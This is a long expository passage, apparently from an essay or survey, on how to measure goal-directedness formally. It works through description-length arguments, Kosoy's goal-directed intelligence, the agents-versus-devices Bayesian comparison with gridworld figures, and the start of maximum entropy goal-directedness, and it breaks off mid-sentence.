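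The method tolerates some mistakes. If the mouse goes the wrong way twice in 20 choices, correcting the cheese explanation takes about 4.4 bits for the number of mistakes and 7.6 for which choices they were. This brings the total to 18 bits, still fewer than the 20 for chance. With three mistakes the total is between 20 and 21 bits, so the cheese explanation is longer than the one for chance. But the result depends on how long we watch, so three mistakes in 20 choices don't show that the mouse has no goal. Over 200 choices with 20 mistakes, the cheese explanation takes about 104 bits, compared with 200 for chance.

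The sum does not include an explanation's range or the effort needed to apply it. A wide-ranging explanation has an advantage only if the record includes a wide range of situations. An explanation that would take a thousand years to apply adds no more to the sum than one we can apply at once, if both are equally long when written down.

### Weighing power against complexity

Adding the two lengths treats one bit of explanation as worth one bit of correction. Rogers did not want to commit to such a rate so early. The series instead describes a hypothetical graph of the greatest accuracy any goal explanation achieves at each level of complexity, with a similar curve for mechanical explanations. If a system is pursuing a goal, accuracy should rise steeply with the complexity of the goal and soon approach perfect accuracy. If the behaviour has no goal, only complicated explanations would be accurate.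 We would judge goal-directedness by comparing the two curves. Rogers had no data to plot and did not know what shape a typical curve would have.

Drawing the graph requires a measure of complexity, and a later post in the series looks for one. Rogers concluded that none of the established measures was quite suitable. The best known is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Using it requires choosing a programming language, which seems arbitrary when measuring a goal. Another branch of complexity theory classifies problems by how fast their difficulty grows with input size, but this applies to families of problems and not to a single explanation.

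Rogers therefore worked from a more general definition. We choose some basic pieces, give each a weight, and choose how we may combine them. The complexity of a thing is then the lowest total weight of the pieces needed to build it. Take a string of 46 digits that repeats "01" and an irregular string of 35 digits. If we can only write one digit at a time, the first string is more complex because it is longer. But if we can write programs, the first string is simpler, because "write 01 twenty-three times" is very short. Likewise, the mouse's 20 turns take 20 bits to list only if they have no pattern that our language can express briefly.

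Another post considers how complex something is to build when we already have something else to start from. This matters because we explain the mouse's behaviour starting from our own model of the maze. If the mouse wrongly believes one passage is closed, its model differs from ours only there. Rogers includes the complexity of changing our model into the mouse's in the complexity of the explanation, and here that change is small. By the end of the post, the project's funding had ended, and Rogers had the parts of a measure but still planned to combine them.

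### Any behaviour maximises something

An unlimited choice of goals is the main threat to the whole approach. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out Shah's argument as follows:

1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So the fact that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function does not imply that it is goal-directed.

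The second premise is hard to deny if we want to say that the stone has no goal. The first is easy to prove. If a utility function assigns 1 to the exact history of what the system did and 0 to every other history, the system has achieved the highest possible utility. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, with a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does.

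Observing the system in more situations doesn't help. For any policy without randomness, we can construct a utility function that assigns positive utility only as long as the system has done exactly what the policy prescribes. This works for every situation that could arise. An even simpler function assigns the same utility to everything. Every policy maximises it, including random ones, because all policies get the same utility.

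Coherence arguments don't establish what makes one explanation of behaviour better than another. They often rely on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that if an agent's choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Shah later explained that the theorem can be seen as a way to describe choices compactly. With ten possible outcomes, there are 45 pairs to choose between, but if the choices are consistent, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough to describe them. Under the theorem's axioms, ten numbers are also enough to describe the agent's choices between the infinitely many possible gambles on those outcomes. But the theorem doesn't restrict what the ten numbers are, so it can't establish whether they represent anything we would call a goal.

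Shah thought people were likely to build advanced AI systems that were goal-directed, but he held that this claim needed its own argument.

### Limiting what can be a goal

One way to limit the choice of goals is to list the permitted ones in advance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* takes a version of this approach, measuring a system against a known utility function, a class of candidate functions, or a set of variables that the goal may concern. If the only permitted goals for the mouse are cheese, water and a place to sleep, nobody can explain its behaviour with a utility function that rewards 20 particular turns.

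The result therefore depends on which goals are on the list. A mouse gathering nesting material may look aimless to somebody who tests only for food, water and sleep, while a long enough list will include the goals we wanted to exclude. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more generally that measures based on behaviour depend on assumptions built into their formal models of goals and agents, and take for granted that we can enumerate and specify goals. Limiting the list works well when we already suspect that a system has a particular goal, but it helps less when we want to know whether the system has any goals at all.

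Another remedy is to allow any goal about the world but no goal about the system's own actions. Shah has a similar intuition that human well-being should count as a goal but "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not. Under this rule, the mouse could have the goal of being where the cheese is, but not the goal of turning left, right, right and so on for its own sake.

Restricting goals to the effects of actions still has a loophole, because actions leave traces in the world. If the floor has a layer of sawdust, the mouse's 20 turns produce a particular trail, and "there should be a trail of exactly this shape" is a goal about the floor. The restriction also excludes some goals that seem genuine, because a dancer may care about the steps themselves and not about anything they bring about. We could close the loophole by allowing only goals about the final state of the world, but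 then a mouse could not have the goal of visiting every branch of a maze once. If we allow goals about whole histories, we again allow the function that rewards exactly what happened.

Training an AI system by grading the results it achieves will tend to remove goals such as running in circles, so there is good reason to expect systems trained this way to care mainly about outcomes. That isn't a reason to limit the definition to goals about outcomes, because we also want to apply it to systems whose origins we don't know.

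The remaining remedy is to allow every goal but count its description length as a cost. This deals with the trail in the sawdust, which takes as many bits to specify as the turns that made it. It also rules out the function that gives everything the same utility. That function costs almost nothing to state, but it predicts nothing either, so we would still need 20 bits of corrections. And it leaves room for the dancer. If she performs the same 20 two-way steps a hundred times, we pay about 20 bits for the list once and save 2,000. (The rule "she always does these steps" saves just as much for the same price, so the bits alone don't show whether the dance is a goal or a habit.)

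*Goals and short descriptions* similarly connects goal-directedness with short descriptions. It starts from lookup tables, which list an action for every situation, and notes that most of them are incompressible. We can check this by counting. With 1,000 situations and two possible actions in each, a table takes 1,000 bits, and fewer than one table in a thousand has a description shorter than 990 bits, because there are over a thousand times as many tables as descriptions that short. A policy trained on a simple reward can have a much shorter description, consisting of the training method, the reward and the environment. The post acknowledges that any table can be described this way if we construct a suitable reward, so the complexity of the whole description is what matters.

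A short description of the policy isn't enough, though. A system that always takes the same action has one of the shortest policies possible, and so does the stone. To explain something, a goal should be much simpler than the behaviour we derive from it.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy turned this idea into a formula. She calls the resulting quantity *goal-directed intelligence*, and it is the clearest example of charging for the length of a goal. It involves the system's policy $\pi$, a utility function $U$, and a set of beliefs $\zeta$ about how the environment works. The policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if we can find some $U$ and $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ with at least as much expected utility as $\pi$ satisfies

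$$C(\pi') \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + C(U) + g$$

$C$ stands for complexity. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta)$ measures how far the beliefs $\zeta$ depart from a neutral starting point $\zeta_0$, so it is a charge for attributing odd beliefs to the system. If we move everything except $g$ to the left, the procedure is easier to follow:

1. Choose a goal and some beliefs.
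2. Work out how well the system's policy does by that goal, given those beliefs.
3. Find the simplest policy that does at least as well, and note its complexity.
4. Subtract the complexity of the goal and the charge for the beliefs.
5. Repeat for other goals and beliefs, and keep the highest result.

The third step measures how rarely a policy drawn at random would do as well as the system, if each extra bit of complexity halves a policy's chance of being drawn. If the simplest policy that does as well has a complexity of 20 bits, we would draw it about once in a million attempts. Goal-directed intelligence is therefore roughly this rarity, expressed in bits, minus the bits needed to specify the goal and the beliefs. Kosoy notes that once we fix the goal and beliefs, this is essentially what Eliezer Yudkowsky had called optimization power.

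The contrived utility functions now fail. A function that rewards exactly what the policy does is about as complex as the policy, so subtracting its complexity from the policy's leaves roughly zero. If every outcome has the same utility, the simplest possible policy does as well as any other, so there is nothing to subtract from. Supposing that the system believes any departure from its policy would be disastrous could have the same effect as a contrived goal, but such specific beliefs also take as many bits to specify as they save.

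One reader objected that we can turn any policy into a reward function by adding a short piece of code, so the policy can't be much more complex than the reward. Kosoy replied that this is true of that reward function but not of every reward function. Under her measure, a goal counts only if it is far simpler than the policy. A goal contrived from the policy in this way is slightly more complex than the policy, so it doesn't count.

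Measuring complexity only by description length creates a deeper problem. "The best policy for this goal, given these beliefs" is a complete description of a policy, and it is barely longer than the goal and beliefs themselves. The policy could then never be much more complex than its goal, and nothing would score well. Kosoy therefore counts computation too. Her measure $C$ is a weighted sum of five quantities: the length of a program that builds the policy, the time and memory needed to build it, and the time and memory needed to run it. The times enter as logarithms, so searching through all the possibilities for $n$ bits adds about as much to $C$ as writing $n$ bits down. A policy scores well only if finding good actions is hard compared with stating the goal. $C$ thus includes the effort of working out a prediction, which two-part description length leaves out.

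Kosoy later found that she could define a version without penalising computation. It uses neutral beliefs that cover every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. No program can calculate these beliefs exactly, so "the best policy given these beliefs" is not a short program that we could run. The drawback is that no computer could run a perfectly goal-directed policy either.

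Several questions about the measure remained open. Kosoy conjectured that a policy with a high enough score must have a well-defined goal and beliefs, meaning that any two goals that give it such a score would call for nearly the same behaviour. This result would be valuable to anyone who hopes to infer a system's goal from its behaviour, but she later thought her formal statement of it was false and that another version might work. A clumsy mouse scores low, even if it tries as hard as any other mouse, because many simple policies do as well as it does. The word "intelligence" in the measure's name is therefore apt, but the measure makes goal-directedness depend more on success than Rogers wanted.

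### When the list of reflexes grows

In the open corridor, "it wants to reach the cheese" takes 6 bits and "it turns towards the smell of cheese" takes 5, and both predicted every choice. Obstacles distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the mouse meets sawdust 20 times and digs every time, though it could have kept turning towards the smell. The rule about smell now needs an extra clause, "if there is sawdust, dig", which we can suppose takes 8 bits. Adding the clause takes fewer bits than correcting the rule separately for each of the 20 choices. (If the mouse had met sawdust only once, correcting that one error would take fewer bits than adding the clause.) With more kinds of obstacle, each of which the mouse meets 20 times, the invented bit counts add up as follows.

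| Kinds of obstacle | List of reflexes (bits) | Stated goal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 29 | 6 |
| 10 | 85 | 6 |

This comparison may seem unfair because the table leaves out knowledge that the goal explanation needs. To predict from the goal that the mouse will dig, we need to know that digging gets a mouse through sawdust. If we added 8 bits to the goal explanation for every such fact, it would grow as fast as the list of reflexes, reaching 86 bits with ten obstacles, and would have no advantage.

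But we can reuse facts about sawdust, because they are not facts about this mouse's preferences. Suppose we replace the cheese in the maze with water, and the mouse, now thirsty, gets past the same ten obstacles to drink. The second goal adds 6 bits and the facts about the obstacles stay the same, so the total is 92 bits, including those facts. A list of reflexes that ties each movement to the smell of cheese needs a second set of clauses for water, which brings its total to 170 bits. We could shorten the list by having its clauses apply to "whatever the mouse is after", but the list would then refer to a goal.

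Kosoy's measure takes the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well as the mouse and subtracts the complexity of the goal, which is 6 bits here. In the open corridor, that policy is the 5-bit rule about smell, so the score is −1 and reaching the cheese shows no goal-directed intelligence. With three kinds of obstacle, and no bits counted for beliefs, the simplest equally good policy might be the 29-bit list, which would give a score of 23. But a program could instead contain the goal and a method of searching for a route, and it would need no new clause for each obstacle. If such a program takes 46 bits, including its computing time, then with ten obstacles it is simpler than the list of reflexes, and the simplest mechanical rule for the mouse's behaviour is itself a search for a way to the cheese. The mouse's score then stays at 40 however many more obstacles we add.

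## Comparing a goal with an input-output rule

A program that contains a goal and searches for ways to reach it is a mechanical rule, but it also specifies what the system pursues, so it is not obvious which side of the comparison it belongs on. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) define the comparison precisely enough for a computer to carry it out. In their terms, we describe a system as a *device* if we state directly which outputs it gives for which inputs, and as an *agent* if we state the function it optimises and derive its outputs from that. Any system can have both kinds of description, so they ask which kind makes the system's behaviour more probable.

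Three informal examples introduce the comparison. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than another path, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because its switching rule and its goal are about equally simple. The third example is the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. Its mechanical description is mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but its goal can be stated in a few words.

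Orseau and colleagues present devices as the counterpart of Dennett's physical stance and leave out the design stance. But their devices are closer to the design stance, because a rule such as "When there is a wall in front, turn" describes how a machine works without mentioning the physical forces involved.

### From behaviour to a probability

We observe a system that receives inputs $x$ and returns outputs $y$, one of each per time step. The calculation has four steps.

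1. List the possible devices and give each a weight $w_d$, with the weights adding up to 1. Each device $d$ gives some probability to the outputs we observed. The weighted average of these probabilities is the *device mixture*, $M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x)$.
2. Do the same for agents. Each possible utility function $u$ has a weight $w_u$ and implies a policy $\pi_u$, so the *agent mixture* is $M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$.
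3. Assume that the system is either an agent or a device, and that each is equally likely before we see what it does.
4. Apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Each mixture is an average, so it can give the behaviour a low probability even if one member fits perfectly. If only one of a trillion equally weighted devices fits, the device mixture gives the behaviour a probability of about one in a trillion. This has much the same effect as penalising explanations for their length.

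### The two likelihoods

The experiments take place in a *gridworld*, a maze made of square cells. A yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way. Four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) have fixed positions. The only possible goals are to reach one of these balloons, and each goal has a weight of 1/4. For each goal, a program works out which moves are best from every cell.

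An agent chooses one of the best moves with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other move with probability $\epsilon$, its error rate. We don't know the error rate, so the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1, giving them equal weight. Suppose that the path has $T$ steps, that the triangle makes a best move at $K$ of them, and that $b_k$ of the four moves were equally good at step $k$. The probability of the path, given the goal, is then

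$$\pi_u(y \mid x) = \left(\prod_{\text{best}} \frac{1}{b_k}\right)\left(\prod_{\text{not best}} \frac{1}{4-b_k}\right)\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{K}}$$

The first product covers the steps where the triangle made a best move, and the second covers the rest. The last factor comes from averaging over the error rate.

A device reacts to two things: what is in the cell in front of it (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colours) and which way it last moved. That makes 24 possible contexts. A fixed rule assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are $4^{24}$ fixed rules, or about 280 trillion. Devices can also make errors, so each context has its own set of probabilities for the four moves, and the calculation averages over all such sets. If context $c$ came up $T_c$ times and the triangle responded with move $i$ on $T_{c,i}$ of them, then

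$$M_d(y \mid x) = \prod_c \frac{3!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

In a new context, the device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle moves up each time that context arises, the probability of moving up rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7, and so on. The agent mixture starts higher. For a given goal with one best move at each step, the probability of that move is 1/2 at first, then 2/3, then 3/4 if the triangle keeps making the best move.

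### Ten steps towards a balloon

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps along a straight corridor towards the magenta balloon, with only one best move at each step. The probability of the path given that goal is $1/2 \times 2/3 \times \dots \times 10/11 = 1/11$. The goal has a weight of 1/4, so the agent mixture gives the path a probability of at least 1/44. The mixture's probability could be higher if another balloon lies in the same direction.

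If all ten steps fall in the same context, with an empty cell ahead and the last move upwards, the device mixture gives

$$\frac{3! \times 10!}{13!} = \frac{6}{1716} = \frac{1}{286}$$

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least $\frac{1/44}{1/44 + 1/286}$, or about 0.87.

Now suppose the corridor zigzags, so the triangle alternates between moving up and moving right. After each move up it faces a wall and goes right, and after each move right it faces a wall and goes up. The ten steps fall into two contexts of five, each with a single move. Each context contributes a factor of $3! \times 5!/8! = 1/56$, so the device mixture gives $1/3136$. The agent mixture still gives 1/44, and the probability of an agent rises to about 0.99.

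The result is different if the same zigzag occurs in an open room with the balloon far away in the top right corner. Up and right are then equally good at each of the ten steps, so the goal doesn't determine which one the agent takes, and the probability from the agent mixture falls by a factor of $2^{10}$. The table includes only the goal of reaching that balloon.

| Ten steps | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of an agent |
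|---|---|---|---|
| Straight corridor | 1/44 | 1/286 | 0.87 |
| Zigzag corridor | 1/44 | 1/3,136 | 0.99 |
| The same zigzag in an open room | 1/45,056 | 1/3,136 | 0.07 |

The low figure for the open room seems right. Wanting the balloon explains why the triangle goes up and right, but not why the two moves alternate so neatly, which an input-output rule does explain.

The corridor results are less reassuring. For a straight path of $T$ steps in one context, the odds in favour of an agent are at least $(T+2)(T+3)/24$, or about 438 to 1 after 100 steps, even though the rule "keep going the same way" predicts every step. The device mixture does poorly because it gives that simple rule no special weight among all the ways of responding to the context. The method would therefore classify a stone dropped down a long shaft with a balloon at the bottom as an agent, although Orseau and colleagues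 start from the view that a stone is not one.

The number of goals also matters. If only one goal fitted the ten straight steps, the agent and device mixtures would give those steps the same probability with 26 equally weighted goals instead of four. With 400 goals, the probability of an agent would be about 0.06.

On so short a path, a single mistake greatly weakens the agent explanation. If one of the ten moves is not a best move, the probability given the goal falls from 1/11 to 1/330, because the triangle could have made the mistake at any of the ten steps and chosen any of three other moves. The goal can still explain the path better if the device mixture also gives it a low probability, as happened with the longest route in the experiments.

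### The gridworld results

Each result is the negative natural logarithm, in nats, of the probability that a mixture assigned to a path. A lower number means a better explanation. With equal priors, a mixture that scores one nat lower than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by 19.5 |
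| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by 6.9 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by 11.5 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by 25.5 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 2.5 |
| Changing goals on the way, with switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, by 34.2 |
| The same path, with switching not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, by 27.7 |

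Circling is easy to describe as a reaction to the last move and the cell ahead, and it doesn't lead to any balloon. The goal explanation scores even worse than chance here. Picking each of the four moves with equal probability would score 34.7 over 25 steps.

A triangle that follows walls can look as if it wants to avoid them, but Orseau and colleagues observe that it seems to lose its agency once we describe it by a rule for turning at walls. The same reasoning led Bennett to reject the thermostat's goal. However, "avoid walls" was not among the four possible goals, so the experiment compared the turning rule with balloon-seeking, not with the goal an observer would be tempted to attribute.

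The published table for wall-following also contains an inconsistency. It gives 17.24 as the negative logarithm of the probability that the triangle is an agent, but the difference between the table's likelihoods is 25.46. The first figure would make that probability about one in 30 million and the second about one in 110 billion, so the triangle is very unlikely to be an agent under either figure.

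Surprisingly, the odds in favour of an agent are higher for the inefficient journey to a balloon (almost 100,000 to 1) than for the direct one (about 940 to 1). Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. The longer path also has more steps on which the two explanations can differ, so we can't simply read the probability as a degree of goal-directedness.

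Random moves get a probability of 0.92 of coming from a device, but both explanations fit the path worse than uniform chance, which would score 138.6. The probability doesn't show this because Bayes' rule compares only the two mixtures, and one can get a high probability even when both fit badly. We therefore need either to check the likelihoods as well or to include chance as a third explanation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* later used chance as its only baseline.

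### When the goal changes

In the last path, the triangle sets off towards one balloon and then turns away to reach the green one. If the agent must have the same goal throughout, a large part of the journey looks like a series of mistakes, so the device explanation fits better.

People often change their minds on the way somewhere, so Orseau and colleagues also tried an agent mixture that allows the goal to change. At step $t$, the agent switches to a different goal with probability $1/(t+1)$ and otherwise keeps its current goal. Allowing switches lowers the score of an agent that never switches by at most $\ln(t+1)$ nats, which is about 4.6 after 100 steps. (The formula for averaging over error rates did not combine well with switching, so they used 50 evenly spaced error rates instead.) For this path, allowing switches improves the agent's score by 62 nats, so the agent description now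 scores better than the input-output rule.

The calculation also updates the probability of each goal as the triangle moves. It can rule out a balloon well before it can identify which of the others the triangle is heading for, and it identifies the green balloon with certainty only after the triangle enters the middle corridor.

If an agent could switch goals at every step without penalty, almost any path would look purposeful, because it could be described as a rapid succession of goals. The probability $1/(t+1)$ prevents this by penalising each switch, and the penalty grows over time. If a system often changes goals, describing it as an agent therefore loses its advantage over describing it as a device, which seems reasonable.

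### Paths chosen by hand

Apart from the random moves, Orseau and colleagues chose the triangle's paths by hand to illustrate kinds of behaviour they already had views about, rather than generating them with an agent or device. They also picked the four goals and designed the device mixture for this particular maze. The results show that the formulas agree with their intuitions on six paths, as a reasonable definition should, but they don't measure how often the method would be right about systems whose nature we could check independently. *Agents and Devices* suggests comparing the method's results with people's judgements.

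The balloons also never move, so a triangle that had memorised one route to the magenta balloon would take the same path and get the same score as a triangle that could find the balloon anywhere. We could tell them apart by moving the balloon or blocking the route, as with the mouse and the sawdust.

The agent explanation also uses more information. We derive the best moves from the whole map and the triangle's position on it, while the devices respond only to the cell ahead and the last move. If the triangle goes straight at one junction and turns at another that looks the same from where it stands, no fixed device of this kind can fit both choices, though one with slightly more information might easily do so. Some of the goal's advantage over the devices may therefore come from the map.

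*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to defining agents by how well an objective compresses their behaviour. The first is that the comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does just what the goal of stopping the water requires, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. This is a good objection to a method that scores a single path, and the stone in the shaft is a similar case. The objection is weaker if we observe the system under many conditions and count all of its responses as the behaviour to explain.

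Their other objection concerns simple settings. When a system makes only one two-way choice, its policy is already so short that a goal can't compress it. The mouse in the forked corridor is such a system, and we can apply the formulas to it. Suppose it makes 20 choices, with the cheese on each side ten times, and always goes to the cheese. With four possible goals, of which only cheese fits, the agent mixture gives about 1/84. For the devices, the result depends on how we describe the contexts:

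- If "smell on the left" and "smell on the right" are separate contexts, each contributes 1/11. The device mixture gives 1/121, and the probability of an agent is 0.59.
- If the two available moves are "towards the smell" and "away from the smell", there is a single context. The device mixture gives 1/21, and the probability of an agent is 0.2.

The disagreement grows as we watch the mouse for longer, because the first figure rises towards 1 as the choices accumulate while the second stays at 0.2. Kenton and colleagues are therefore right that the method is unreliable here, though the problem is more that compression depends on the vocabulary we allow the rival explanation than that compression is impossible.

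### Replacing devices with random tables

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. Their own measure keeps the use of Bayes' rule but simplifies both sides. On the goal side, they draw a reward function at random and find a policy that is best or nearly best for it. On the other side, they draw a table of actions at random, one action for each state. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probabilities under the two procedures:

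$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random table})}$$

Ten states and four actions allow about a million tables, so a policy that results from one random reward function in a thousand would score about 1,000. Computing the ratio directly is impractical in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which procedure produced a policy. If each procedure produced half of the examples and the classifier gives probability $p$ to the reward procedure, the score is $p/(1-p)$.

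In small artificial environments, the most informative feature was whether the policy chose to stay where it was. Policies that came from rewards did this less often. The measure was less convincing in a simulated taxi game with 500 states. Xu and Rivera took policies trained to deliver passengers and changed 70 or 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera call their tests in this game inconclusive.

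Their simplification also loses much of what made the device mixture a serious alternative to a goal. A random table is an input-output rule, but almost certainly a complicated one with no pattern. A policy can therefore be more likely to come from a reward than from a random table even if a simple rule explains it better than a goal does.

### If devices include every program

The natural way to stop the result depending on a hand-made list of devices is to include every device that a computer could simulate. Orseau and colleagues consider a version of Ray Solomonoff's prediction method, which gives each program a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. If some program of length $\ell$ describes the system correctly, the mixture's total loss is at most $\ell$ bits more than that program's, however long we watch. Under this weighting, "Keep going the same way" would get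 a large weight, as it should.

But the programs now include planners. Suppose that a program of $c$ bits can take any utility function, work out the best moves, and make them with the right error rate. If we attach a utility function $u$ that takes $\ell(u)$ bits to state, we get a device of about $c + \ell(u)$ bits that behaves exactly like the agent with that goal. If the agent mixture weights each goal by $2^{-\ell(u)}$, then

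$$M_d \;\ge\; \sum_u 2^{-(c+\ell(u))}\,\pi_u \;=\; 2^{-c} M_g$$

Dividing gives $M_g/M_d \le 2^c$, so the goal explanation can never lead by more than $c$ bits, no matter how long the system pursues its goal or how many obstacles it gets past. This is why the mouse's score stopped at 40 in the earlier example with the growing list of reflexes.

If the planner takes 40 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can reach a trillion to one, so the bound matters little in practice. But $c$ depends on the programming language. In a language where planning is a built-in command that takes one bit, the odds can't exceed 2 to 1, so the probability that a system is an agent can't exceed 2/3, even for a chess champion.

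Counting every program as a device except the ones that pursue goals would remove the bound. One reason to exclude them would be that anyone who explains behaviour by a planner with a goal inside it is using a goal explanation under another name. But a definition of goal-directedness can't rely on this exclusion, because we would need to know already which programs pursue goals.

### Charging for computing time

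Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening the bound with a *speed prior*, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. A planner may be a short program, but it has to examine many possible futures before each move, so it gets less weight as a device.

The agent explanation needs the same planning. Predicting what a system with a certain goal will do requires working out its best moves, and the agent mixture doesn't count this work. The omission matters little in a small maze but a great deal in Go, where "it wants to win" takes a few words to state, yet nobody can compute the best move in most positions.

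If we count computing time only against devices, we can make a mechanical rule look like an agent by redescribing it as a goal. Suppose that a slow rule takes 100 bits to write down and that its running time adds another 20, for a total of 120. We can disguise the rule as a goal with a utility function that rewards following the rule. If the disguise adds 5 bits, the agent description totals 105, because running time no longer counts. The rule now looks like an agent by a margin of 15 bits, although its behaviour has not changed. Orseau and colleagues recognise that if we can represent any device as an agent, everything may look like an agent.

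They suggest penalising agents as well, for example by giving each utility function a weight of $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$, so that every bit of the goal counts twice. The disguised rule now has a penalty of 210 bits as an agent and still 120 as a device, so it is correctly classified as a device.

The factor of two has no deeper justification, and it doesn't work in every case. If a rule takes 10 bits to state and its running time adds 40, it totals 50 bits as a device. The disguised version totals 15 bits before the adjustment and 30 after it, so the rule still looks like an agent. The adjustment can also misclassify systems with real but complicated goals. If the planner takes 40 bits and its running time adds 20, a system with an $\ell$-bit goal totals $\ell + 60$ bits as a device and $2\ell$ as an agent. However well it pursues its goal, it counts as a device if that goal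 takes more than 60 bits to state, as human goals surely would.

Counting the bits for planning on both sides would be fairer, but it restores the bound. The same system would then take $\ell + 60$ bits to describe as a device and $\ell + 20$ as an agent, and the difference is again the planner's 40 bits. The gridworld experiments don't test any of these schemes, because they use four equally weighted goals and devices too simple to plan.

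### A goal for every fixed rule

In principle, any input-output rule can be restated as a goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved a result of this kind in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They let the observer choose both the system's goal and the environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. The goal is to make some event happen at least once, and the system is rational if it makes this as likely as possible.

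They show that for every deterministic policy there is a goal and an environment for which that policy is the only best one. To construct these, they assume the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would immediately make success impossible. A wall-following triangle would then be following walls because it believes that a single step away from them would make it fail.

This goal and these beliefs together predict exactly what the system will do, unlike a utility function that scores every outcome the same. A goal and beliefs can't predict a randomised policy this exactly. If a policy that mixes two courses of action is best, each course must be equally good by itself, so the mixture can't be the only best policy.

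McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", and they say the Bayesian comparison of agents with devices is one approach that would have to overcome it. We can't identify agents by looking for behaviour that only a goal could produce, because no such behaviour exists when goals and beliefs can be chosen freely. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether agents and non-agents can in principle be told apart in this way.

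The theorem does not affect the gridworld results, where the map is fixed and there are only four goals. It also doesn't rule out a weighted comparison. Such a specific belief would count as complicated, as in Kosoy's measure, so it would get a small weight unless the policy was very simple. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank attributions of goals and beliefs, which is what weights are meant to do, and they doubt that this particular attribution would often be useful for explaining a real system. But when every program is a possible device and every deterministic policy has a matching goal, the result depends on how we set the weights, and we can't learn how to set them by observing the system for longer.

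## Comparing a goal with chance

The comparison of agents with devices depends on weights because there are so many possible devices, and some of them imitate agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt, NeurIPS 2024) avoids this problem by allowing only one rival explanation, which is that the system picks each action at random, with every action equally likely. This removes the need to weight the rivals or choose a language to describe them in. The resulting measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

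For a known goal, the calculation has four steps.

1. Write the goal as a utility function, and list every expected utility that some policy could achieve.
2. For each of these levels of success, find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts what the system does.
4. Take its average log-likelihood and subtract the log-likelihood that chance would get.

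### The most random policy

Many policies usually fit a given goal and level of success. Suppose we know only that a mouse in the forked corridor reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time. It might go towards the cheese four times in five, whichever side the cheese is on. Or it might always find cheese on the right and find cheese on the left only three times in five, which also averages 80 per cent. The second policy includes a difference between left and right that is unrelated to wanting cheese, so we shouldn't predict it from the goal.

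Choosing the most random policy excludes such extras. The usual measure of randomness is *entropy*, which is 0 for an action that is certain and about 0.69 nats for a fair coin toss. The policy that treats both sides alike has an entropy of 0.50 nats, and the lopsided one has 0.34.

The general rule, known as the principle of maximum entropy, is to choose the most random distribution consistent with what we know. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also mention a formal justification. Predicting with the most random distribution would minimise our expected loss if an opponent could pick the true distribution from all those consistent with our information.

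MacDermott and colleagues adapted this method from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour. Brian Ziebart's version models the person as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. As Gleave and Toyer explain, this lets us treat poor choices as random mistakes, so no behaviour is impossible under the model. If we instead modelled a mouse as a perfect cheese-seeker, a wrong turn would have a probability of zero, so a single wrong turn would rule out cheese as the mouse's goal.

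Here we measure only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what it knows when it makes them, which is called *causal entropy*. If we measured the randomness of the whole path instead, we would include randomness from the environment. We would then expect a mouse to prefer a windy ledge to a sheltered passage, because the wind could blow it in unpredictable directions.

### Beta and the mouse

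When there is only one decision to make, all the most random policies have the same form:

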